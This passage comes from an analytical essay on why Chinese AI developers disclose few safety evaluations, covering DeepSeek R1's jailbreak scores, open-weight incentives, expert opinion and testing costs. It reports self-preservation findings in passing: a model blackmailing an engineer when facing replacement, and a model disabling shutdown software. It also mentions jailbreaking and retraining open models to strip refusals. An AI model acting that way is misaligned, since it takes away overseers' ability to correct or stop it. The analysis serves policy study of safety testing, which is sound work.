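| Jailbreak resistance | The same questions combined with prompts from a set of 2,232 jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| Chemical and biological misuse | No separate test | None reported | None reported |
| Cyber misuse | Questions on cybercrime, without a separate score | None reported | None reported |
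| Loss of control | No test | None reported | None reported |

DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages and compared R1 with American models. With the filter, R1 got 85.9% of the available safety points, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 88.3%. Without the filter, R1 got 74.2%, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%.

A critic complained in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the evaluation was thorough but static, whereas real attackers keep trying new attacks. The jailbreak test partly addresses this, but it used a fixed set of prompts. DeepSeek also didn't report trying to remove R1's refusals by retraining it, which is the obvious attack on an open model.

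The *Nature* paper showed that DeepSeek could run safety tests and write them up, but the company's V4 report the following year had no safety section. DeepSeek faced Chinese content rules and American export controls in both years. The clearest difference is that *Nature*'s reviewers could recommend against publishing the paper, while nobody outside DeepSeek had to approve the V4 report. The two documents also had different purposes, and the company's priorities may have changed. Even so, the contrast suggests that DeepSeek supplies safety results when someone whose approval it wants asks for them.

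If other developers behave in the same way, journals, hosts and large customers could get more results published without any new law, though they would probably have to name the risks they want covered. Scientific American doesn't report which risks the reviewers raised. If the reviewers asked about safety in general, DeepSeek itself chose to concentrate on content and jailbreaks, but if they asked about weapons or loss of control, it met only part of their request.

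DeepSeek may have had more to disclose, since it reportedly ran private tests for dangerous capabilities. Chang and Hsiao report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. If that is why DeepSeek withheld its results, a reviewer or customer who asked for them might not have received them, because the request would have conflicted with what the Chinese government wanted.

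### Dangers that a developer can't fix

The results for R1 also show why a developer of open models might prefer not to report a danger. DeepSeek's filter compares each user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, another DeepSeek model checks the conversation against 11 rules, and the system may then withdraw the answer. People who download the weights don't get this filter unless they build one themselves, so the jailbreak result that applies to them is the 85.9% measured without it rather than the 4.3% measured with it.

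A company with a closed model can report a danger and its fix together, but the developer of an open model can't repair copies that other people already have. As tech360.tv reports, an update to the official AI Safety Governance Framework warned that open-sourcing foundation models would "widen their impact and complicate repairs".

This could discourage testing as well as publishing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a test will reveal a serious danger. A closed developer that could fix it with $1 million of extra safeguards would face an expected cost of $100,000:

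0.10 × $1 million = $100,000

An open developer that would have to cancel a release worth $20 million would face an expected cost of $2 million. If it cared only about money and didn't expect to be blamed for any harm, it would be better off not knowing.

But an open developer that tests before release has less drastic options than cancelling the release. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed. The fear of finding a danger that can't be fixed therefore better explains why developers stay silent after a release than why they fail to test before it.

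DeepSeek published the 85.9% figure eight months after it released R1, so it was at least sometimes willing to report a weakness it could no longer fix. It advised businesses that use the model to add a similar filter. That advice is sensible for a company with a customer service chatbot, but someone who wants help with a weapon will leave the filter out.

### Political refusals and foreign customers

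DeepSeek's safety report suggests one way a company can avoid drawing foreign customers' attention to censorship. The company grouped its 28 types of harm under discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethical issues, and published a score for each group. The closest type to a political category was "threats to national security", which it placed under illegal behaviour and didn't score separately. Its filter requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies", but the report has no figure for how often this leads to a refusal.

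Huawei took the opposite approach for the Chinese market. It worked with Zhejiang University to build a version of the model called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which it presented at a launch ceremony. The advertised features include blocking politically sensitive content (Jackson, 2025, *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*).

The contrast between Huawei and DeepSeek is consistent with the idea that political refusals help sales in China and hurt them elsewhere. It doesn't show why DeepSeek chose its categories, because Huawei is a different company with different customers. But DeepSeek's scores for other harms do show that a developer can report on safety without giving a figure for political refusals.

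### Too many releases?

The nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count released 857 models in about 5.7 years, an average of 17 a year for each company, or one every three weeks. No company is likely to run a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations that often, but a company could test only its flagship models.

Flagship models also follow each other quickly. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was attracting attention in June 2026, and by 10 September Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was covering the staged release of GLM-5.3. If a model leads for only three months, two weeks of testing before launch would take up about 15% of that time.

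For open models, though, testing doesn't have to delay sales. Moonshot allowed itself up to 11 days between launching K3 and releasing its weights. Mistral took 23 days with Large 4 and used the time for outside testing.

A rushed developer could also publish its results late, and most of the results SemiAnalysis found did come out after launch. But many of the releases without any safety disclosure had been available for years. Lack of time can explain a missing result on launch day, but it is a poor explanation a year later, unless the team has moved on to the next model and nobody has asked about the last one.

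### When safety reports could help sales

Chinese developers increasingly depend on foreign customers, which gives them a commercial reason to win trust abroad. Graylin and colleagues found that companies planning to expand abroad often resist government investment because state ownership can become a liability there. These companies are therefore willing to give up government funding to appear trustworthy.

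But a report on pathogens wouldn't address the most common reasons for distrust, such as ties to the Chinese state. A test of how easily outsiders can hijack a model's agents would be more useful to a business. American officials had already published poor results for DeepSeek on this kind of test, so a better result would have been worth advertising. It is therefore harder to explain commercially why the V4 report leaves out hijacking tests than why it leaves out pathogen tests.

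Commercial explanations don't fit DeepSeek well. According to Graylin and colleagues, it is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, and its valuation rests on its reputation as a national champion and on expected state support. Prestige may matter more to such a company than sales, which would help explain why it made an effort for *Nature*.

Some Chinese commentators think safety reports already sell models. Shortly before the Shanghai conference in July 2026, the technology outlet LeiTech accused American companies of using them to advertise how capable their models are. Its main example was an Anthropic test in which Claude, facing replacement, blackmailed an engineer over an affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic published the result when it launched Claude Opus 4, and news outlets in China and abroad covered it widely. LeiTech compared such reports to AnTuTu, a smartphone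 benchmark. Phone makers that refused to run it seemed to lack confidence, while others tuned their phones to score well without improving them much in daily use.

LeiTech infers the motive largely from the timing, but a company that only wanted to warn its users would also publish at launch, when people start using the model. The article is also careless in places, attributing the image generator Firefly to Google DeepMind in one sentence and to Adobe in the next. Still, Anthropic got publicity, whatever it intended, and if describing a model as dangerous helps sell it, Chinese developers seem to be missing an opportunity.

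Chinese developers may lose less by saying little than it seems. If readers treat danger as a sign of ability, they will treat a reassuring result as a sign of weakness. The British institute's finding that K3 was far behind the leading models at hacking would have seemed at odds with Moonshot's claims about coding. OpenAI and Google could publish reassuring results for gpt-oss and Gemma 3 without looking weak because both companies also had stronger closed models. If this explanation is right, Chinese developers would probably start to publish alarming results as they catch up, at least for skills that customers want. Z.ai's publicity for GLM-5.3's hacking scores fits this prediction, although the company presented them as a strength in cyber defence.

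LeiTech also criticized American companies' choice of which dangers to describe. It wanted them to spend less time on blackmail by imaginary office assistants and more on biased recruitment software, fake news images and cloned voices used to defraud elderly people. A Chinese developer that shared this view might consider an American system card a poor example to follow, even if following it would bring in customers.

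## Do Chinese developers think catastrophic risk is less serious?

A company that thinks its models couldn't cause a catastrophe has little reason to test for one. Chinese companies may think this about their models, but most of the evidence on Chinese views of AI risk comes from people outside those companies. It helps to separate four groups.

| Group | Influence on technical reports | Main evidence of their views |
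|---|---|---|
| Scientists at universities and state laboratories | Indirect, through advice and training | Papers, speeches and open letters |
| Officials and legal scholars | Indirect, through the rules | Essays, articles and regulations |
| Company founders | Direct, because they set priorities | Occasional remarks and a leaked talk |
| Company engineers | Direct, because they test the models and write the reports | Occasional posts and papers |

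Some academics also work for AI companies. Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978, is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells safeguards for AI systems. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that this gives Zhang some incentive to stress the risks.

### A study of 102 texts

SemiAnalysis, the firm that counted safety disclosures, also examined 102 texts by Chinese experts from 2023 to September 2026. Frontier or loss-of-control risk appeared in 86% of the texts by technical scientists, but only 22% of those by legal scholars and 23% by officials. The technical scientists favored making development conditional on safety in 22 of their 42 texts.

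Chinese scientists do write about catastrophic AI risks. About 36 of the technical texts (86%) mention them, but a text can mention a risk in order to play it down, so 86% is an upper limit on the share that express concern. At least 14 of those texts do not make development conditional on safety.

The 102 texts are also not a random sample of experts. People who find a subject unimportant seldom write about it, and a prolific author can count several times. Suppose that worried scientists are k times as likely as unworried ones to produce a text that enters the study. If p is the true share of worried scientists, their share of the texts will be:

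share of texts = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If worried scientists were 5 times as likely as unworried ones to be represented in the texts, finding worry in 86% of the texts would mean that only 55% of scientists were worried. If they were 10 times as likely, it would mean that 38% were.

This kind of selection affects the gap between the groups less. If k were 5 for officials as well, their 23% would correspond to about 6%, still far below the scientists' 55%. The gap would shrink or disappear only if selection worked differently in each group. That is possible, because editors and conference organisers ask scientists about the technology's future and lawyers about liability, privacy and copyright.

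An official's text may reflect the official's job more than personal belief. For example, Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the minister of state security's September 2026 essay included threats to the political regime among six risks from AI. The gap between scientists and officials also suits SemiAnalysis's argument that Beijing won't slow AI development, which is a reason to check how its researchers sorted the texts.

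None of the three percentages describes the companies. A survey of researchers at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot would be much better evidence, especially if it were anonymous, but none appears to have been published.

### What the scientists say

Some senior scientists were concerned about catastrophic risk before the current models existed. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory, wrote in 2015 about machines that could surpass the human brain and improve themselves. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The paper covered models that nobody can interpret and systems that evade control. He later signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

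Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed another statement that year, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees.

Logogram thinks such statements are unlikely to be for show, because most of the speeches and articles were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. Prominent people in China avoid contradicting the Party, but they have considerable freedom to comment on issues where the leadership has no settled view.

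Someone can worry about one AI danger without worrying about the others. In 2022 Zhang Bo said that people had "already lost control" of neural networks when the networks were still rudimentary, but he dismissed the idea that anyone would misuse AI to create weapons. A developer with the same views might test a model for unpredictable behaviour but not for whether it could help someone create pathogens.

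Scientists' public statements are also an imperfect guide to what their laboratories do. Huang has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but the Beijing academy hasn't become a major producer of safety research. Zhou's laboratory has done much of the best Chinese work on testing for dangerous capabilities. Both scientists speak publicly about risk but run very different programmes, so a founder's opinions may not predict much about a company's tests either.

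Other scientists put development first. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount". He opposed restrictions imposed "because of one concern or another", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which is based on reporting by the South China Morning Post.

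But Gao also said that restrictions should apply to systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. A system that changes its own objectives is close to a textbook case of misalignment, and someone would have to test models to find out which ones can. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, also objected to letting a few chief executives set the pace, but he proposed strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation. Gao and Gong both reject a slowdown, but neither position implies that developers can skip dangerous-capability evaluations.

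The same distinction matters for the SemiAnalysis figure of 22 texts out of 42. Making development conditional on safety is a policy, and the people who wrote the other 20 texts may fear the same dangers but prefer a different remedy. Huang has said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp.

Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has long argued that large language models are the wrong route to general intelligence. A researcher who agrees would see little reason to check whether today's models might escape human control. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes similar doubts outside the laboratories, where a growing number of Chinese academics, journalists and policy specialists consider the technology overhyped.

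Chinese experts may be more worried about catastrophic risk than they say publicly. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, by Zhuang and the Carnegie Endowment's Matt Sheehan (2026), found that China's technical and policy communities were sceptical of American proposals to slow down but hadn't rejected them outright. In conversation, some influential members of the policy community said they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one possible response. These people advise on policy and don't necessarily build models, but their concern shows why a lack of public alarm is weak evidence that people aren't worried in private.

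### What the founders expect

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, keeps a low profile. The fullest evidence of Liang's views is a record of a closed meeting with investors in May 2026, which leaked in July. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that invested in DeepSeek confirmed the record was genuine. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site that published a version of the text, warned that it was produced with speech recognition and AI editing, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. The record is therefore more reliable for the gist of what was said than for the exact wording.

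Liang described the development of AI as a staircase:

1. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step before it answers, was the step for 2025.
2. Agents are the step for 2026.
3. Continual learning, which would let a model keep learning as it works, comes next.
4. A "singularity" may follow, when a model can do almost everything people can do, including the research needed to build its own successor.
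5. Robots that work in the physical world come last.

The fourth step is what American researchers call recursive self-improvement. Many of them fear it most because people might lose the ability to check each new version. Liang expects and is working towards it. iFeng, another Chinese news site, published 52 remarks from the meeting, including one that DeepSeek builds its models first of all to be useful to DeepSeek itself, because this is the fastest way to AGI.

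Liang also spoke at length about restraint, by which he meant restraint in business. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months, and Liang argued that a company that tried to keep all the benefits of AI for itself would fail. According to Huxiu, DeepSeek intends to release the weights of its strongest future models too. Liang thinks this restraint makes DeepSeek more likely to achieve AGI, and doesn't treat it as a reason to go more slowly.

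Huxiu's summary of the meeting has five headings: vision and strategy, the route to AGI, commercial policy, competition and computing power, and organisation. None is about safety. The closest topic in iFeng's collection is hallucination, which Liang called a product problem that DeepSeek would work on but did not consider a priority. This is modest evidence that catastrophic risk isn't central to Liang's thinking. But he was speaking to potential investors, and a founder who worried about loss of control might not raise it with them.

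Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as its goal and that other labs talk about self-improvement in their earnings calls. Chorzempa admits he is an outlier in thinking Chinese firms take these ideas so seriously, but the leaked record of Liang's talk supports his view for at least one of them.

Some observers think Chinese firms expect human-level AI but not superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab describes a similar view among Chinese scientists, who tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly through robots and feedback from the physical world, rather than suddenly through software. People who expect this would also expect more warning, because the pace of physical feedback limits how fast a robot can learn.

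Qian's description only partly fits Liang's staircase. The staircase is gradual, and in iFeng's version even the singularity is gradual. But it puts self-improving software before robots, and it gives no reason to think a model that can design its successor would stop at human level. The description may fit the professors better than it fits DeepSeek.

Founders may also expect somebody else's model to become dangerous first. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that in January 2026, figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai) warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up with the United States. Chorzempa says the Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can build on American companies' work on alignment and security.

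That plan has some merit. American researchers publish many of their methods, and a follower can copy a training technique that works. But test results for one model may not hold for another that was trained differently. Tests of an American model could not have shown how often DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash disables shutdown software. Many American safeguards also run on the developer's own servers, so they wouldn't apply to a model that people download.

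Chinese developers' excuse that they are behind should also have become less persuasive during 2026. Five months after the January warnings, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie predicted a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year. Mythos had alarmed the White House, and a developer that expects to match it can't easily argue that its own models are too weak to need testing.

The China Media Project also lists Baidu, Huawei, the internet security firm Qihoo 360 and a ByteDance subsidiary among the signatories of the December 2024 pledge on AI *anquan*. Because *anquan* is ambiguous, the pledge is weak evidence of what the founders believe.

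### An engineer's essay

On 13 September 2026, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, one of its researchers, Liu Shengyu, published a personal essay on living with AI systems that surpass people. Zhang (2026) translates long passages from the essay in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels for AI chips and expects AI to write them equally well within six months to a year.

Liu recognizes that this could go badly. The essay describes one possible future in which AI frees people from scarcity, and another in which a few technology companies control most of the resources and the best AI, while everyone else makes do with weaker AI. But Liu sees no point in holding back, because other companies would build the same systems anyway, and calls the competition a "cruel arms race" that leaves no choice but to join in.

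Liu worries most about who controls the technology. The essay compares Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and says Liu stays at DeepSeek because of its policy of cheap, open models. On this view, releasing the weights is a safety measure. A report on how the same weights could help a terrorist would give arguments to people who want to keep powerful models closed.

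Someone can therefore fear that AI could be disastrous and still see little value in a system card. But releasing weights openly to stop one company from controlling AI also gives them to anyone who wants to misuse them, and the translated passages don't explain how Liu would deal with that.

Liu is only one engineer, and specializes in low-level software. DeepSeek neither endorsed the essay nor asked Liu to remove it. Readers on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two sites popular with Chinese technologists, overwhelmingly supported it, and some dismissed the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as alarmism. But online comments over-represent people with strong feelings, and many of these readers were angry about Amodei's hostility to China, which is separate from the risk of a pandemic.

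An earlier dispute over Amodei's comments on DeepSeek produced milder reactions. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* reported that in several chat groups its author shares with leading Chinese engineers and investors, many thought Amodei wasn't entirely wrong but had left out important facts. One engineer complained that American AI executives were all calling for restrictions on China's industry. Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek also helped write the *Science* article that asked developers of advanced models to be more transparent about safety, which is another reason not to treat Liu as typical.

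Unfamiliarity with the arguments probably doesn't explain Chinese engineers' silence. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined more than 60 mainland media pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness". The Chinese summaries were generally credible and conveyed the essays' urgency, though they often avoided discussing competition with the United States and the Party's control.

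### Four beliefs that discourage testing

Thinking that risk is "less serious" can mean several things, and they have different consequences for a safety team.

| Belief | Where it appears | Likely effect on dangerous-capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI is overrated | Zhu and the sceptics Fu describes | The tests look pointless |
| AI is powerful but people can govern it | Policymakers | The tests make sense, but seem less urgent |
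| American companies will solve the hard problems first | Companies, according to Chorzempa | The tests look like someone else's job |
| The main danger is that a few companies control AI | Liu | The tests address the wrong danger |

CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) attributes the second belief to most Chinese policymakers. People who hold this belief can still favor a great deal of testing. Aircraft engineers, for example, test aircraft thoroughly because they think they can make them safe.

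New evidence would also affect the four beliefs differently. A demonstration that an open model can carry out a serious cyberattack would undermine the first belief and probably the third, but Liu could reply that everyone now needs an equally good model for defence.

### Does private conduct fit disbelief?

A founder's silence reveals very little, because most founders would stay silent whatever they believed. Suppose that 80% of worried founders would say nothing in public, for fear of upsetting investors or officials, and that 90% of unworried founders would say nothing because they had nothing to say. Someone who began with even odds that a founder was worried should lower the estimate only slightly after hearing nothing:

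0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) = 47%

Private tests are more informative because they cost money and bring no publicity. If 60% of worried companies would test privately for hacking and self-replication, but only 15% of unworried ones, learning that a company had run such tests would raise even odds to 80%:

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 80%

DeepSeek reportedly ran tests of this kind but did not publish the results. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post article that relied on an unnamed source, so the evidence is weaker than a published result. If the story had only an even chance of being true, the estimate would be about 56%. A company may also run the same tests without being worried, for example because officials asked for them or to learn how well its model could hack.

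The other examples from 2026 also suggest that at least some companies take hacking seriously. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for security reviews. A company would have little reason to weaken its product if it thought the danger was imaginary. Holding back weights is more ambiguous, because a company can earn more from a model while nobody else can host it.

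All of this evidence concerns hacking or self-replication. There is no similar evidence that the companies worry about pathogens, and Graylin and colleagues' contacts in Shanghai said that laboratories paid little attention to biological misuse. Disbelief is therefore a better explanation for the missing pathogen tests than for the missing hacking results. Companies may take hacking more seriously because they can already see the danger. The news has reported software flaws found by AI, but no one has yet traced an epidemic to a language model.

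Concern among a company's leaders doesn't guarantee disclosure either. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments, according to Lee, but later released GLM-5 without results on pathogens or loss of control. In the United States, Elon Musk's company xAI failed the Future of Life Institute's index in July 2026, and two months later Musk backed Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown.

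Lee has a simpler explanation, which is that Chinese companies worry more about a political violation that could damage the business than about a future catastrophe. A founder could think a catastrophe quite possible and still deal with the regulator's questions first, because a content failure could stop next month's launch. An outsider couldn't tell that company from one whose founder didn't believe in the danger.

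## Do the developers lack the staff and computing power to test?

Even a founder who takes catastrophic risk seriously needs people and chips to test for it. DeepSeek had fewer than 200 employees when R1 made it famous, and all Chinese developers face American limits on the chips they can buy. A small company struggling to train its next model may have nobody free to test whether its current one could help someone make a pathogen. This explanation is much less plausible for large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

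### How many people work on safety?

Chinese developers publish almost nothing about the size of their safety teams. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Zhipu (now Z.ai) treated the number of technical staff working mainly on safety research as confidential. OpenAI mentioned several teams but gave no number. xAI reported four people, three on research and safeguards and one on product safety. Mistral doesn't seem to have published a figure. Even *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* relies partly on guesses about how organisations divide their staff.

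Total headcounts are easier to find. The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) puts DeepSeek at about 300 people in July 2026. It gives more than 800 for Z.ai in mid-2025 and about 2,500 for Anthropic. An AI-generated company profile in Caixin Global's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026) puts Moonshot at just over 300. If DeepSeek or Moonshot had a safety team the size of xAI's, it would make up about 1.3% of the company:

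4 / 300 = 1.3%

xAI later published some dangerous-capability results for Grok 4.1. It may have hired more people in the meantime, but a start-up of 300 could probably manage something similar.

In June 2026, after raising $7.4 billion, DeepSeek said it would at least double every department. According to The Strategist, one of its job postings sought engineers with "an attacker's perspective" who could write code that exploits software flaws and design tasks to measure the model's performance. Testing for cyber misuse requires the same skills, but DeepSeek wanted them for an agent that finds vulnerabilities. An earlier round of 17 postings, described in Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026), included an "Agent Data Evaluation Expert".

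These advertisements don't show whether DeepSeek had a safety team. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, which covers six Chinese developers in June 2026, doesn't count safety roles separately. Epoch AI also warns in an analysis of American laboratories that postings show which roles a company wants to fill, not whom it already employs.

ByteDance has disclosed more. In August 2026, TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) described a new top-level department alongside Seed, the company's AI research unit. In October, Seed announced an Alignment & Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) cites a report in The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, that Seed was the first Chinese frontier lab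 with a separate department for safety and alignment.

If The Paper is right, none of the other leading developers had such a department by then, though they may still have had people doing the work. Alibaba, for example, divides the work between the Qwen model team and the company's security team, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### What the tests cost

Developers rarely publish how much computing power their evaluations use, so the figures below are rough estimates. They are compared with the training of Mistral's Large 4, which used 3,800 chips. Running that many chips for 30 days, probably less time than the training took, comes to about 2.7 million chip-hours.

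| Test | People | Computing, as a share of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Public question sets | One or two engineers for a few days | About 0.01% |
| Agent tasks, such as breaking into a practice network | Several engineers and security specialists for weeks | About 0.5% |
| Retraining an open model to remove its refusals | A few machine-learning engineers for weeks | About 2% |
| Expert red-teaming | Biologists, chemists or hackers for weeks | Very little |
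| Laboratory trials | Dozens of volunteers and trained supervisors for months | Very little |

For the question sets, take the 16,458 answers that the K2-Horizon researchers collected from each model. Suppose that each answer runs to 2,000 tokens, or word fragments. Suppose also that 64 chips, the minimum Moonshot recommends for K3, produce 2,000 tokens a second between them:

16,458 × 2,000 / 2,000 ≈ 16,500 seconds, or 4.6 hours

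That is about 290 chip-hours. Agent tasks take longer because the model works through many steps. With 300 tasks, ten attempts at each and 500,000 tokens per attempt, the same chips would need almost nine days, or about 13,000 chip-hours. The retraining estimate assumes 500 chips for five days. Any of these assumptions could be badly wrong, but even ten times the estimate for agent tasks would be only 5% of the chip-hours used in the training run.

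Staff are a larger expense in testing than computing power. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models, spend $5 million and $15 million a year. It assumes that OpenAI, which pays higher salaries, might need $25 million to do the same work. That is a thousandth of $25 billion, the post's lowest estimate for training GPT-6. People at AI companies told the blogger that most of the cost would come from things like complexity and personnel.

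These are one blogger's guesses, and the share would be larger for a Chinese start-up. A testing budget of $25 million would be about 5% of DeepSeek's annual revenue, but only 0.3% of the money it raised in June 2026:

$25 million / $500 million = 5%
$25 million / $7.4 billion ≈ 0.3%

DeepSeek released V4 before it raised that money, so cost is a better excuse for gaps in the V4 report than in later ones. It is still a poor excuse for leaving out public question sets, which would have cost very little to run.

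### Do chip restrictions reduce testing?

Some of the people Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai argued that American chip restrictions leave laboratories with fewer resources for testing. This is partly true, because a chip running a safety test can't train a model or serve a customer at the same time. The scarcer chips are, the more a developer gives up for each hour of testing.

But the tests use little computing power. If tighter controls halved a Chinese developer's chips and it still ran the same agent tests, they would take up 1% of its computing power instead of 0.5%.

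Developers also have the computing power to run long lists of capability tests. They could run a set of questions about dangerous biology on the same machines in much the same way. Expert red-teaming and laboratory trials depend little on computing power, so more chips wouldn't make them much easier.

The chip argument is more convincing when it concerns engineers' time. Graylin and colleagues note that Chinese laboratories spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese-made chips. If 30 engineers at a 300-person start-up spent a third of the year on this, the company would lose ten person-years of work, as much as ByteDance's ten new researchers would do in a year. Some of those engineers could have run question sets or built agent tests, although few would know how to assess a virology protocol.

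ByteDance is subject to the November chip rule too, but it has promised its new team computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams get. The promise appeared in a recruitment post, which is weak evidence of what the team will receive, and AsiaOne quotes no figure. ByteDance also has far more money than Moonshot. Still, its managers evidently thought they could spare the chips.

### Could developers hire outsiders?

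A developer without its own specialists could pay someone else to run the tests, because the skills exist in China. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested about 20 models for its frontier risk report. It also trains large models and runs OpenCompass, which tests models on hundreds of benchmarks. Graylin and colleagues call it perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for evaluating frontier models.

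Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs a platform that monitors models for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. The platform began with models from 15 developers in China and abroad, and Concordia AI launched a second version in July 2026. ChinAI reports that CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, also invites companies to register for its safety assessments.

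More Chinese researchers are learning these skills. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 in April 2026. Most of the research groups are at universities. ByteDance's Responsible AI team was one of the few corporate groups on the 2024 list, but its researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States.

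Chinese developers already recruit heavily from universities. Epoch AI found that campus postings made up nearly a fifth of their open engineering roles. The developers asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 years at American laboratories. Counting only the postings that state a figure narrows the gap to 3.4 years against 5.5. Recruiting this way suits a company that wants graduates who have already published on AI safety, but it is less likely to attract experienced virologists.

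One objection is that outside tests are shallower than internal ones. Concordia AI's platform relies on benchmarks, which take fewer resources than most other tests. Graylin and colleagues point out that a thorough evaluation needs more than a public API. Testers may need earlier versions of the model, records of its internal activity and an understanding of how safety training changed it.

This matters less for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone with the weights can examine the model's internal activity or train away its refusals. Outsiders still lack the earlier versions, the training data and, usually, access before release. They can download an open model only when everyone else can, so they need the developer's permission to test it while the results could still affect the release. Mistral gave its outside testers that permission for Large 4.

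Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Alibaba might hesitate to give Shanghai AI Laboratory access to an unreleased model, because the laboratory builds its own models and could be a competitor. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory has the legal power to demand such access, so its skills are available mainly to companies that ask for them.

A company without a safety team may have nobody to work out which tests matter, find testers and persuade managers to delay a release if the results are bad. But one employee with the founder's support could order a test, and DeepSeek commissioned one in 2026. Acting on an alarming result takes more people, because the company has to retrain the model and test it again.

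### Shortage or choice?

A lack of staff doesn't seem to be the main reason developers publish so little. The large firms have more people than the start-ups, but they published results for a smaller share of their releases, partly because they release so many variants. Alibaba has safety staff in two teams and still published no dangerous-capability results for Qwen 3.5 Max.

Zhipu's answers to the 2025 survey are better evidence against a shortage. The Future of Life Institute asked whether companies had trained their latest models to excel at potentially dangerous tasks and then tested them, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss. Zhipu said it had done this for biology, chemistry, hacking and persuasion, while OpenAI and xAI said they hadn't for their flagship models. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 report from that summer included no such results.

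If the answer was accurate, Zhipu had the staff and chips to run the tests and then left the results out. But the company gave no details, and it added "Political" as a fifth area, so it may have thought the question was about harmful content. In that case, its tests could have been much easier than the question implied. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai appears to have reported such training only for deception and autonomy.

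Z.ai also told the Future of Life Institute that it had a named commander for AI safety incidents and a round-the-clock duty roster, and that it had run at least one full emergency drill in the past year. A company that can staff such a roster can probably spare two engineers to run a question set. However, the people on the roster may deal mostly with forbidden content and may know nothing about pathogens.

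There is little sign that the large firms tried to build safety teams and couldn't find the people or the money. ByteDance wanted ten researchers, which a company of its size could have hired years earlier. It seems more likely that its managers hadn't thought the work important enough. In the October recruitment post, Seed gave a business reason for changing course, saying that safety and alignment would determine whether models could be deployed at scale.

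It is harder to tell whether the start-ups lack the resources to test or choose to use them elsewhere. With about 300 people, Moonshot would notice the loss of any engineer it moved from K3 to safety. But that is still a decision about priorities, as DeepSeek's use of human graders to assess V4's writing suggests.

A shortage of resources is most plausible for the hardest pathogen tests, which need experienced virologists, volunteers and laboratory space. Few software companies anywhere have these, but a developer doesn't need them to run a public question set on dangerous biology.

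## Did the reports change after Beijing signalled concern?

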